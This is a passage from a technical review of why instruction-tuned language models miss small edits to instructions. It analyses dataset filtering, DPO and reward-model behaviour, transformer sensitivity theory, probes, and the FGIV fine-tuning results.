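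*SeDi-Instruct* loosens the threshold to 0.85 because discarded instructions waste paid calls to a model. The text-message pair would still fail the filter. *SeRL* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning on instructions that a model generates itself, still uses the stricter rule and discards any instruction with a similarity above 0.7.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

*WizardLM* (2023) applied Evol-Instruct to Alpaca's 52,000 existing instructions, which had been generated with Self-Instruct. ChatGPT rewrote them in four rounds, using one of six prompts picked at random in each round. Five prompts made the instruction more demanding, and the sixth asked for a completely new, rarer instruction in the same domain. The prompt for adding constraints told ChatGPT to add one more requirement, using only 10 to 20 extra words.

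The researchers then discarded a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT judged that it added no information to its predecessor, if the response to it was a short apology or contained only punctuation and filler words, or if it had copied phrases from the rewriting prompt. None of these tests limits how similar the instructions can be to one another. Finally, the researchers merged the original instructions with the rewritten ones from every round, about 250,000 in all.

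Evol-Instruct therefore contains related instructions. For example, it might turn a request for a story about a dog into a request for a story about a dog in which nobody speaks. The added requirement changes which responses are acceptable, so a model trained on both requests can learn that the extra words matter. But a story without dialogue satisfies both, and Evol-Instruct never deliberately adds a third request that requires dialogue. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, which produces a chain of increasingly demanding requests rather than a set of alternatives like those in FGIV.

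If ChatGPT received the prompt for adding constraints one time in six, it received it about 35,000 times over the four rounds. The researchers trained WizardLM on only 70,000 of the 250,000 instructions, to match the size of a rival model's training set. If they chose those at random, the chance that both members of a given pair were included was about 8%, which leaves roughly 2,700 pairs in which the second instruction adds a constraint to the first, assuming that every rewrite worked. Most would differ by ten words or more, so few would count as contrast pairs in the sense used here.

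### Selecting for diversity

Developers often have more data than they want to use, and many select a varied subset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which scores every example for usefulness and then goes through them from best to worst until it has selected enough. It skips any example whose embedding is too close to that of one already chosen, as measured by cosine similarity (based on the angle between the two lists of numbers).

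The effect on a contrast pair depends on the threshold and the embedding model. The plot by Yang and colleagues suggests that changing one requirement usually moves an instruction's embedding very little. If so, a strict threshold would exclude the lower-scoring member of the pair. The test compares only the instructions, so it treats two examples with nearly identical instructions and opposite responses like exact duplicates.

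Selection can break up pairs even without a similarity test. The same study limits training to 10% of the available data from Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. A random 10% sample would keep both members of a pair about 1% of the time.

These filters are useful because generators repeat themselves and training on copies wastes computing time. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which combines several large collections to study the inner workings of instruction-tuned models, warns that similar and duplicate data can harm both training and evaluation. A filter could keep contrast pairs by dropping an example only when both its instruction and its response are similar to another example's. It would still lose pairs in which one response is wrong for its instruction and resembles the other response.

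### What recent open mixtures contain

Tülu 3 is a better guide to current open practice than Self-Instruct. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that Tülu 3's developers collected 23,327,961 candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and ended with 939,344 SFT examples, about 4% as many. Parts of the mixture still come from the older methods, such as Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. The mixture also includes FLAN v2, a collection of standard language tasks; WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT; and Persona IF, a synthetic set for precise instruction following.

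*Tulu 3* (2024) emphasizes decontamination, which removes training data that overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. Unlike near-duplicate filtering, which compares training prompts with each other, decontamination compares them with test prompts, so it would affect a contrast pair only if the pair resembled a test question. Much of the Tulu 3 mixture came from sources other than Self-Instruct, so the Self-Instruct rule is not evidence about the whole mixture. The list of sources doesn't show how many close neighbours the mixture contains.

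Precise instruction following makes up about 6.5% of the SFT examples in the later Olmo 3 recipe, compared with about 3% for Persona IF in Tülu 3. A larger share gives the model more practice with constraints, but the additional examples could all be about different subjects.

### Common and rare constraints

Two newer collections come with figures on the kinds of constraint they contain. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, started from the roughly 30,000 examples in Persona IF and built RECAST-30K, whose instructions have 13.4 constraints on average. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, built VerInstruct for reinforcement learning, with about 22,000 instructions that have 6.2 constraints on average.

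| Collection and kind of constraint | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| RECAST-30K, checked by a program | Length, keywords, required opening | All lower case, all capitals, no commas |
| RECAST-30K, checked by a language model | Style, background information, format | Emotion, role playing, situation |
| VerInstruct | Format, content and style (77.7% together) | Length and keywords (22.3% together) |

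Writing entirely in capitals is one of the rare instruction types in RECAST-30K. When Dong and colleagues tested six strong models, the models followed this instruction less reliably than word limits. But word limits also caused many failures, even though length is among the most common types in RECAST-30K. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models were not trained on RECAST-30K and the makers of several have not disclosed their training data.

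Balancing the constraint types would not create contrast pairs. If a corpus has 10,000 instructions, each on a different subject, and half say "at least 400 words" while the other half say "at most 400 words", the two bounds are balanced but there are no contrast pairs. If it instead has 5,000 subjects, each with one instruction of each kind, there are 5,000 pairs. A table of constraint types would be the same for both corpora.

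Researchers built RECAST-30K and VerInstruct by deriving constraints from existing responses, which favours instructions without opposing pairs. If a response has 450 words, a program can add "at least 400 words" to its instruction but not "at most 400 words", because the response would violate that limit. Guo and colleagues then generated new responses to the enriched instructions, and Peng and colleagues kept only the instructions and the means of checking them. Neither group reversed a constraint to create an opposing version of the same request.

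The collections' sizes also suggest about one enriched version per original example. RECAST-30K has 29,939 instructions, almost the same number as Persona IF. Peng and colleagues sampled 25,000 examples and kept about 22,000 after dropping those with fewer than two constraints. Two requests on similar subjects might resemble each other by chance, but with 13 constraints each, they would usually differ in many ways at once.

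Such data still improves instruction following considerably. Reinforcement learning on VerInstruct raised the prompt-level pass rate of Tülu 3's SFT model on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B model on several collections, and it scored 42.7% on IFEval with Evol-Instruct, 73.9% with Persona IF and 76.3% with RECAST-30K. These scores are not directly comparable with the Tülu 3 results, because Guo and colleagues used a more lenient scoring rule. A model can evidently become much better at single prompts without a corpus designed around contrast pairs. IFEval doesn't measure paired success, so these results don't show whether the same models became better at noticing small edits.

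### Where similar instructions do occur

Some ordinary corpora contain many nearly identical prompts. In older collections such as FLAN, the developers wrote a few instructions for each task and reused them with different texts. *WizardLM* criticizes these collections for this lack of variety. But most of this repetition is not contrastive, because two prompts that ask for a summary of different articles contain the same instruction, and two templates for one task usually ask for the same thing in different words. A template can yield a contrast pair if the part that varies is a requirement, such as the target language in "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German".

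*MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, provides a clearer counterexample. Its developers used GPT-4o to turn existing questions into training examples, varying the instruction's language and wording, the output style and the expected answer format (a letter, a number or a full answer). A model trained on this data can therefore see the same question with incompatible answer formats, which resembles the change of label that Lim and Lim used to expose failures. However, two versions of a question may also differ in the instruction's language and wording and in the output style.

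User logs are another likely source. Someone who dislikes a reply may resend the prompt with one word changed, and a log would record both versions. WildChat contains one million conversations, with hashed IP addresses that could help researchers group requests by user. *Breaking the Block* lists WildChat among its sources, along with the Tülu 3 mixture and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of one million conversations with 25 models. It reports that many datasets contain a significant amount of similar or duplicate data, but it doesn't report how much of that similarity involves a changed requirement.

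Even real contrast pairs in a log may be poor training material. Users often ask for a change in a follow-up message, such as "make it shorter", instead of repeating the whole request. If the logged reply to an edited prompt missed the edit, SFT would teach the model to miss it too. Developers who select a varied subset of the log may also remove the pairs. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, starts with requests chosen for diversity from WildChat and Alpaca.

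That project then adds randomly drawn combinations of rules and constraints to the requests. This can produce contrast pairs only if a developer uses the same request more than once. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) combines constraints of 26 types, all but three from IFEval, and adjusts their values so that one response can satisfy all the constraints in a prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for three paragraphs, the word limit has to allow at least 30 words, and if it requires some keywords, the list of forbidden words can't include them. These checks prevent contradictions within a prompt but have no effect on contradictions between two prompts.

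### What a direct count would require

No study found by early October 2026 counts the contrast pairs in an instruction-tuning corpus, so the evidence that they are scarce is indirect. That evidence is fairly strong for collections that apply the Self-Instruct filter, because it removes nearly all one-word edits by design. The evidence is much weaker for large mixtures that include templates and user logs.

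Someone could do this count on an open corpus. The 939,344 examples in Tülu 3 form about 441 billion possible pairs, but standard search methods can find each instruction's nearest neighbours without comparing them all. Sorting the results would be harder, because along with contrast pairs the search would also return exact copies, harmless rewordings and templates filled with different material. A person or a model would have to decide whether the two instructions in each pair require different responses, and check that each response meets its own instruction.

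A count would still not show whether the number was too low. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps with this question by offering a theory developed to choose training data for behaviours that are rare in pre-training. Its upper bound on the weight that a model still gives to rival behaviours after n training examples is proportional to exp(B − nε/8). B measures how strongly pre-training favours the strongest rival over the desired behaviour, and ε measures how well an average example distinguishes the desired behaviour from the rival that is hardest to rule out.

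Applied to contrast pairs, the bound suggests that their number matters more than their share of the corpus. Suppose the rival behaviour is to write long answers whatever the length limit, and only one example in a thousand helps to rule it out. The average ε is then very small, but a corpus of a million examples still contains a thousand useful ones. Whether that is enough depends on B, which will be large if the model has a strong habit of writing at length. The theory can't be used to calculate how many examples are needed, because it treats training as idealized Bayesian updating and the researchers did not test it on contrast pairs.

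OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on private user data, and the companies behind today's leading closed models do not release their instruction-tuning corpora, so outsiders can't count the contrast pairs in them. These corpora may contain many such pairs, especially if developers add training examples in response to users' complaints. A company could settle the question for its own models by publishing the number of pairs, without releasing the data.

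## Why a model can fit such data without attending to the constraint

A shortage of contrast pairs can cause models to miss small edits only if a model that ignores a constraint can score almost as well in training as one that follows it. Even without such pairs, a model could learn what "casual" means from unrelated requests and apply it everywhere.

### The cost of ignoring a rare constraint

In SFT, a model's loss depends on the probability it assigns to the given response, and an outcome with probability p adds −log₂ p bits. Suppose every instruction in a corpus specifies a polite or casual tone, every response has the specified tone, and 2% of the instructions specify a casual one. A model that ignores the specified tone can do no better than assign a 2% probability to a casual tone. Its loss from tone is then 5.64 bits on each casual example and 0.03 bits on each polite one, an average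 of 0.14 bits. Using the tone instruction perfectly would eliminate this loss.

| Share of the rarer tone | Average cost of ignoring the tone | Cost per word of a 400-word response | Cost on a rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.0025 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.0012 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.00035 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.00003 bits | 9.97 bits |

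If everything else in a 400-word response adds one bit of loss per word, ignoring the tone in the 2% case raises the total loss by only 0.035%, which a developer watching the average loss would hardly notice.

However, the average understates how much a model can learn from the rare examples. During SFT, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, so the tone is clear once a response has opened with "Hey". Most of the 5.64 bits therefore fall on the first few words that reveal the tone, where they produce a strong correction. Rarity can slow how quickly the model learns the rule, but it doesn't prevent learning, especially if the model already knows from pre-training what casual writing looks like.

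The calculation also assumes that every response follows its instruction. If one response in ten has the wrong tone, using the instruction saves only about 0.05 bits per example in the 2% case, rather than 0.14.

### Clues elsewhere in the instruction

The calculation's other main assumption is that nothing else in the instruction indicates the tone. Suppose that half the requests are for polite messages to supervisors and half are for casual messages to friends. A model can predict the tone perfectly from the recipient, so ignoring the words "Be polite" and "Be casual" doesn't increase its loss, even though the table seems to imply an increase of one bit when two tones are equally common.

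In general, ignoring a constraint C increases a model's loss by H(T | R) − H(T | R, C), where T is the feature of the response that C controls, R is the rest of the instruction, and H is the average remaining uncertainty about T, in bits. The increase depends on how much C adds to the information R gives about T, not on how often each value of C occurs.

Contrast pairs increase the loss from ignoring the constraint because they change C and keep R the same. If every request to a supervisor appears once with "Be polite" and once with "Be casual", the recipient no longer predicts the tone, and ignoring the instruction adds one bit of loss per example. If only 1% of the examples belong to such pairs and the recipient determines the tone in the rest, ignoring the instruction adds an average of about 0.045 bits per example.

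### Preference pairs that a response-only score can satisfy

DPO has a similar gap. Its loss on one example is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the instruction, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. A response has probability π under the model being trained and π₀ under the reference model, a fixed copy from before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference.

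*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two formulas behind the DPO loss. The first is the loss for a reward model, which scores responses: −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r is the score. The second expresses that score in terms of the language model: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the instruction x, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same instruction, leaving the DPO loss.

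Suppose the reward depends only on the response, so that r(x, y) = g(y). If the preferred response in every pair is better in itself, for example more accurate, then a g that measures that quality ranks every pair correctly. Scaling up g then brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

Such a g can exist even when the instruction determines which response is better. If no response appears in more than one pair, g can score every preferred response high and every rejected one low. This may be memorization, in which case the reward would do badly on new pairs. But a perfect score on the training pairs doesn't prove that the reward uses the instruction.

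A model trained with a response-only reward would still react to instructions, because it starts from the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible replies, one polite and one casual, and the reference model's odds of giving the polite one are 3 to 1 when the user asks for politeness and 1 to 1 when the user asks for a casual tone. If the reward g is higher for the polite reply, training multiplies both odds by the same factor. With a factor of 4, they become 12 to 1 and 4 to 1. The model now follows the request for politeness 92% of the time instead of 75%, but it follows the request for a casual tone only 20% of the time instead of 50%.

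Swapped pairs rule out this kind of reward. Let x₁ ask for a polite message and x₂ for a casual one, with y₁ and y₂ as the matching replies. The data then contains two preferences:

- For x₁, y₁ is better than y₂, which requires g(y₁) > g(y₂).
- For x₂, y₂ is better than y₁, which requires g(y₂) > g(y₁).

No g can meet both requirements. Scoring the replies equally gives the lowest possible loss, one bit per comparison, which is the same as guessing. Adding a separate score for the instruction doesn't help, because that score cancels just as Z(x) does. Only a reward that depends on how the response fits the instruction can rank both pairs correctly.

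Even then, the reward may rely on a crude measure of fit, such as word overlap between request and response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists this overlap as a possible bias of reward models. A reward based on it could correctly score a swapped pair in which one instruction asks for a mention of apples and the other for a mention of pears. It would fail on "Mention the price" and "Do not mention the price", because it would favour the reply containing "price" for both instructions.

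### How far real reward models ignore the prompt

Reward models respond to features that have little to do with the request. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes how they tend to give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and may prefer exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, found that reward models preferred well-presented responses to ones with better content. Suppressing internal features associated with style during scoring raised accuracy on the hard part of a test called RM-Bench by 7.3 points on average across six reward models.

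These results show that presentation influences the score, but a reward model can overrate responses with bold text and still base its score partly on the prompt. Measuring how much the model ignores the prompt requires holding the response fixed and changing the prompt.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, then scored each response under its original prompt and under a copy that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for a prompt that mentioned a white person scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the version that mentioned a black person. Responses written for the version that mentioned a black person also scored higher under the prompt that mentioned a white person, but only by 0.153.

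The average of these two figures, about 0.24, is a general preference for one prompt over the other. It has no effect on training methods that compare only responses to the same prompt, because it cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO. Half the difference between the figures, about 0.09, is a bonus for matching a response to its own prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. A reward that depended only on the response could not produce these bonuses, so this reward model does use the prompt.

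A demographic attribute is not a constraint, and responses to the two versions may differ little, so the size of the bonus is not definite evidence about word limits or tone. No study found by early October 2026 directly measures how much reward models ignore constraints. A suitable test would score the same two responses under both prompts in a contrast pair and count how often the ranking reverses.

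### What missing neighbours leave undecided

The problem predates instruction tuning. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) studied how a classifier can learn from single words when the right answer depends on how the words combine. For example, "amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or negated.

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) models biased data collection as rejection sampling. Suppose that, in unbiased data, half the reviews containing "amazing" are favourable. If collectors discard each unfavourable one with probability r and draw another example, the favourable share becomes 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, it is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share, and it makes the misleading pattern more statistically significant.

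Editing existing examples can remove the pattern. Under strong independence assumptions, Gardner and colleagues proved that the practical way to do this is with edits that change the label about half the time. They then examined the contrast sets Gardner and others published in 2020. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer at a median rate of 43% across words, and most words in the edited questions no longer predicted the answer. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the single-word patterns looked much the same as before.

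This result doesn't transfer directly to instructions, because the word "casual" should predict a casual response. When the instruction states a tone, the recipient shouldn't determine it. Still, the result is a reason to mix edits that change the meaning with edits that preserve it. A model trained only on edits that change the answer might learn to change its answer whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't.

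Gardner and colleagues also explain why random examples provide so little information about small edits. If an input has 100 yes-or-no features, a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no two that differ in exactly one feature, so the data doesn't determine what happens when one feature changes. A function whose output hardly ever changes in response to such a change may fit every example, and training that favours simple functions may produce it. Adding edited copies of examples, with labels that differ from the originals, rules that function out.

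### Do transformers prefer functions that change little?

Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, seem to have such a preference in simple settings. Researchers measure this preference with sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output. The table gives the average sensitivity over all n-bit inputs.

| Function | What it computes | Average sensitivity |
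|---|---|---|
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are 1 | Grows in proportion to √n |
| PARITY | Whether the number of 1s is even | n |

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats sensitivity as a measure of complexity, since the output of a low-sensitivity function depends on only a few bits. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its parameters usually make the function much less sensitive. Training therefore has to find parameters within a very small region, and parameters slightly outside it produce large errors.

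They also tested what transformers learn when the data doesn't fully determine a function. They created random functions of 10 bits, which have 1,024 possible inputs, and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of those inputs. The models filled in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones, especially with fewer training examples. This is close to the behaviour that Gardner and colleagues predicted for a learner that favours simplicity.

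When the choice between "at least" and "at most" decides the answer, the output depends on one part of the input, so the task resembles FIRST more than PARITY. Transformers learn FIRST well, and the brittleness theorem gives no useful bound for it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one-word constraints are hard for transformers to learn.

A newer theoretical result seems to contradict this. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has some inputs for which no single-bit change affects the output. FIRST has no such inputs, so transformers should fail to compute it when inputs are long enough. But in their experiments, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The researchers caution that the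 failures may begin only at lengths beyond those used in practice.

Chat models also differ from the models in these theories. Hahn and Rofin analyse encoders that read the whole input at once and return a single value. Their proofs are about very long inputs and the shape of the loss, not about the course of training. A chat model generates hundreds of tokens one at a time and has already learned a lot about language before it sees its first instruction.

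A general preference for stability also cannot explain the full range of behaviour in large models. It might explain why a model gives the usual answer to a negated question, but not why equivalent requests for an exact word count have very different success rates, or why answers are much shorter when commas are banned.

Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY becomes easy when a transformer writes down intermediate results, because each step then depends on only a few earlier values. Reasoning before answering might likewise help a model combine many constraints. It would not help a model that identifies an altered condition and then dismisses it, as Qwen3-32B often did on altered puzzles.

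### What a probe can and can't show

If models often failed because a constraint had no effect on them, their internal activity might show signs of this. Researchers commonly look for such signs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method to how neuroscientists use classifiers to decode information from brain scans.

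Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an IFEval++ prompt, using the model's activations at the last input token, before it wrote anything. They trained each probe on 200 prompts that the model had followed and 200 that it had not, then evaluated it on 600 of each. They also asked the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 9 and measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the prompt's text. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen followed prompt above a randomly chosen failed one, with 0.5 being chance.

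| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The activations clearly contain information about success that is missing from the models' stated confidence. But the researchers call the probes "far from being a reliable predictor", and they chose the best layer using the same prompts they report results on, so the scores may be slightly too high. Heo and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked whether models "know" internally when they follow instructions.

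A probe that accurately predicts compliance from a model's activations does not show that the model understood the constraint. Suppose a model always writes 300 words, whatever length the prompt asks for. It passes every prompt that says "at most 400 words" and fails every prompt that says "at least 400 words". The activations almost certainly differ between the two prompts, so a probe could learn to tell them apart and predict compliance with an AUROC of 1.

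The probes may also just detect which kinds of prompt are hard. Suppose two types of constraint are equally common, and a model passes 90% of prompts with one and 40% of prompts with the other. A classifier given only the constraint type would have an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as the probes. Constraint types in IFEval++ vary widely in difficulty, and Dong and colleagues did not compare their probes with such a classifier.

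Other projects use stricter comparisons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the prompt's word count. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) argues that we should expect a probe to succeed, since a model that produces two outcomes must represent the difference somewhere. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone reached about 0.80, so the probe should be judged by its 17-point gain over those features rather than its larger gain over chance.

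Contrast pairs can make probing more informative. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a 256-scene test for robot-control models in which several instructions refer to different objects in the same image. A probe has to find the object that the instruction names, which it can't do from the image alone. But most of each image is background, and the correct label for the background is the same for every instruction. A probe could therefore label most of the image correctly without any information from the instruction, so the relevant measure is its accuracy on the objects.

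A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as Yoon and colleagues did in their experiment on negation. The IFEval++ probes involved no such intervention, so they can't show whether the failures occurred because the constraint had too little influence or because the model had difficulty carrying it out.

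## Fine-tuning experiments that add near-identical instructions

If models miss small edits because their training data lacks contrast pairs, adding such pairs should help more than adding the same amount of ordinary data. Yang et al. and Dong et al. each fine-tuned models on families of similar instructions. Scores rose in both studies, but neither included a control with the same amount and kind of data.

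### Fresh responses and minimal revisions

Yang and colleagues set aside 170 original instructions for FGIV-Eval and kept the remaining 1,603 for training. Adding the variants GPT-4 wrote brought the training total to 8,705 instructions, or about five and a half per family. They collected responses to the variants in two ways.

For the FGIV-A set, GPT-4 answered each variant from scratch, so its answers could differ from the original response in ways unrelated to the edit. When the text message to the supervisor had to be casual instead of polite, GPT-4's new reply called the errand unexpected and promised to make up the time the next day. Neither detail is in the polite reply, so the two differ in content as well as tone.

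For FGIV-R, GPT-4 received the original instruction and response and had to change only what the variant required. Its casual reply makes the same request as the polite one, to leave a bit early to pick up the son, but has a different greeting and looser phrasing. But GPT-4 followed instructions less well this way, scoring lower on FGIV-Eval. If the training responses have a similar error rate, about one in eleven responses in FGIV-R fails to follow its instruction.

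The researchers then built preference pairs for DPO. For each instruction, the preferred response is the one written for it, and the rejected response is one written for a sibling, meaning another instruction in the same family. Doing this for both instructions in a pair of siblings gives a swapped pair, like the polite and casual messages in the previous section. Both responses are competent, so the rejected one is worse mainly because it answers a different instruction.

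A family of five instructions allows 20 such comparisons, but Yang and colleagues kept at most five per family, chosen at random, for a total of 6,445. This weakens the design because a random sample often contains only one half of a swapped pair, which a response-only reward can rank correctly. Such a reward cannot rank both halves correctly, nor every comparison in a longer loop, such as when response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If five comparisons are drawn at random from 20, about 60% of families will contain a swapped pair or a longer loop. In the other 40%, a response-only reward could rank every comparison correctly.

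### Scores on FGIV-Eval

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained six chat models with DPO and SFT together, using the preferred responses for the SFT part. As a control, they trained the same models on only the original instructions and their responses. This control appears as "seed-only" in the table.

| Model | Before training | Seed-only | FGIV-A | FGIV-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.71% | 56.32% | 60.29% | 60.44% |
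| Qwen1.5-7B | 61.91% | 71.03% | 72.06% | 70.59% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.41% | 66.32% | 67.79% | 71.18% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58.82% | 62.56% | 64.41% | 65.15% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 73.53% | 72.06% | 79.26% | 81.62% |
| Orion-14B | 56.62% | 62.21% | 68.82% | 68.38% |

FGIV-A beat the control on all six models, and FGIV-R beat it on five. The average gains were 3.7 and 4.5 points, but they varied widely by model. Qwen1.5-14B gained 9.6 points from FGIV-R, or 65 more passes out of 680. Qwen1.5-7B gained nine points from the ordinary seed data alone. FGIV-A raised that score by one point, and FGIV-R lowered it by 0.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but Llama-2-13B gained less over its control than Llama-2-7B did.

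The largest gain is partly due to a weak control. Training on the seed data lowered Qwen1.5-14B's score on all four benchmarks in the study, and the gain is 8.1 points when measured from the original model instead. The drop may have come from a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment during training larger. The published SFT learning rate for this model was four times the rate for combined training.

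### Variants, extra data and DPO

The seed-only models were trained on fewer examples and without DPO, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variants. The July 2024 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues also reports SFT-only scores for all six models, which the final version omits. The next table gives the gain over the seed-only control in percentage points. FGIV-A uses the "fresh" responses and FGIV-R uses the "revised" ones.

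| Model | Fresh, SFT only | Revised, SFT only | Fresh, DPO and SFT | Revised, DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +4.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | +4.3 | +1.9 | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Orion-14B | +4.9 | +3.8 | +6.6 | +6.2 |
| Average | +2.4 | +1.7 | +3.7 | +4.5 |

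With SFT alone, the average gain was about two points. Llama-2-7B's gain of nearly three points is about 20 more passes out of 680, which could be due to chance. Revised responses did better than fresh ones for only two models under SFT, but for four once DPO was added. This fits the paper's argument that nearly identical responses focus DPO on the edit, although the differences are small and the two kinds of training used different settings.

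Even the SFT comparison gives the variants an advantage, because the full set has more than five times as many instructions as the seed set. Yang and colleagues varied the number of families in an ablation on Llama-2-7B, which allows a rough correction for this difference in size. The instruction counts below for the smaller sets assume families of average size.

| SFT data | Instructions | Fresh responses | Revised responses |
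|---|---|---|---|
| 250 families | about 1,360 | 55.29% | 53.97% |
| 500 families | about 2,700 | 56.47% | 57.06% |
| 1,000 families | about 5,400 | 57.06% | 56.62% |
| All 1,603 families | 8,705 | 59.12% | 59.26% |

The seed-only control, with 1,603 instructions and no variants, scored 56.32%. This was slightly above the result for 250 families, which contain almost as many instructions, and about level with that for 500 families, which contain many more. For this model, then, a near-identical instruction helped no more than an unrelated one, even though the researchers placed each variant in the same training batch as its original so that both affected the same update.

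Variants are still a cheap way to get more data, since the whole augmentation process cost about $500. But this ablation gives no evidence that the contrast between instructions causes the improvement. It covers only the weakest of the six models, apparently with one run per setting, and Qwen1.5-14B and Orion-14B gained more from the variants.

On the same model, DPO alone reached 58.68% with either set of responses, and DPO with SFT reached 60.29% and 60.44%. The combined method is therefore only eight passes ahead of SFT alone. The study also has no control with ordinary DPO, in which the rejected response might be a poor answer to the same instruction, so we can't tell whether sibling responses make better rejected examples than poor answers do.

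Some of the gain may also come from training on instructions written in the test's style. GPT-4 rewrote every instruction in FGIV-Eval using the same procedure that produced the training variants. The variant-trained models had been trained on thousands of such rewrites, while the control models had been trained on none.

### Other instruction-following benchmarks

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on IFEval, on FollowBench, which adds constraints level by level, and on InfoBench, which checks each requirement of an instruction separately. These are the averages over the six models:

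| Benchmark | Before training | Seed-only | FGIV-A | FGIV-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGIV-Eval | 61.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| IFEval, lenient scoring | 44.4% | 42.9% | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| FollowBench | 47.2% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| InfoBench | 79.5% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The researchers interpret their results as evidence that the models became more sensitive to subtle changes in instructions. However, the largest gain over the control was 7.5 to 8.3 points on IFEval, about twice the gain on FGIV-Eval, and IFEval doesn't test subtle changes. This suggests that the models became better at meeting constraints in general. FGIV-Eval can't distinguish this general improvement from greater sensitivity because it doesn't measure paired success.

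### Recognizing which response fits

The detection test, in which a model judges whether a response matches an instruction, comes closer. All six untrained models scored below 75% plain accuracy, which a model would get by always answering no.

Yang and colleagues don't name their measure, but it is almost certainly balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on matches with the success rate on mismatches. All 36 scores for the six models are possible under this measure, although only about 41% of two-decimal percentages would fit it by chance. Plain accuracy is ruled out because Llama-2-7B scored 53.43%, which is impossible on 2,720 pairs, since 1,453 correct answers would give 53.42% and 1,454 would give 53.46%. Under balanced accuracy, always answering no would score 50%, and the untrained models all scored higher.

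| Training | Average detection score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
| Seed-only | 64.2% |
| SFT, fresh responses | 66.9% |
| SFT, revised responses | 64.7% |
| DPO and SFT, FGIV-A | 75.8% |
| DPO and SFT, FGIV-R | 76.7% |

SFT on the variants made little difference, but adding comparisons between siblings raised the average by 9 points with fresh responses and 12 with revised ones. This is the study's best evidence that these comparisons teach a model to tell similar instructions apart. The benefit varied by model, with Qwen1.5-14B reaching 86.8% with FGIV-R and Llama-2-7B only 58.0%.

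Recognizing the right response is also different from writing it. Llama-2-7B did better on the detection test when trained on FGIV-R with DPO alone than with DPO and SFT together (64.1% versus 58.0%), but its own responses passed FGIV-Eval slightly less often (58.7% versus 60.4%).

### Training on relatives of the test prompts

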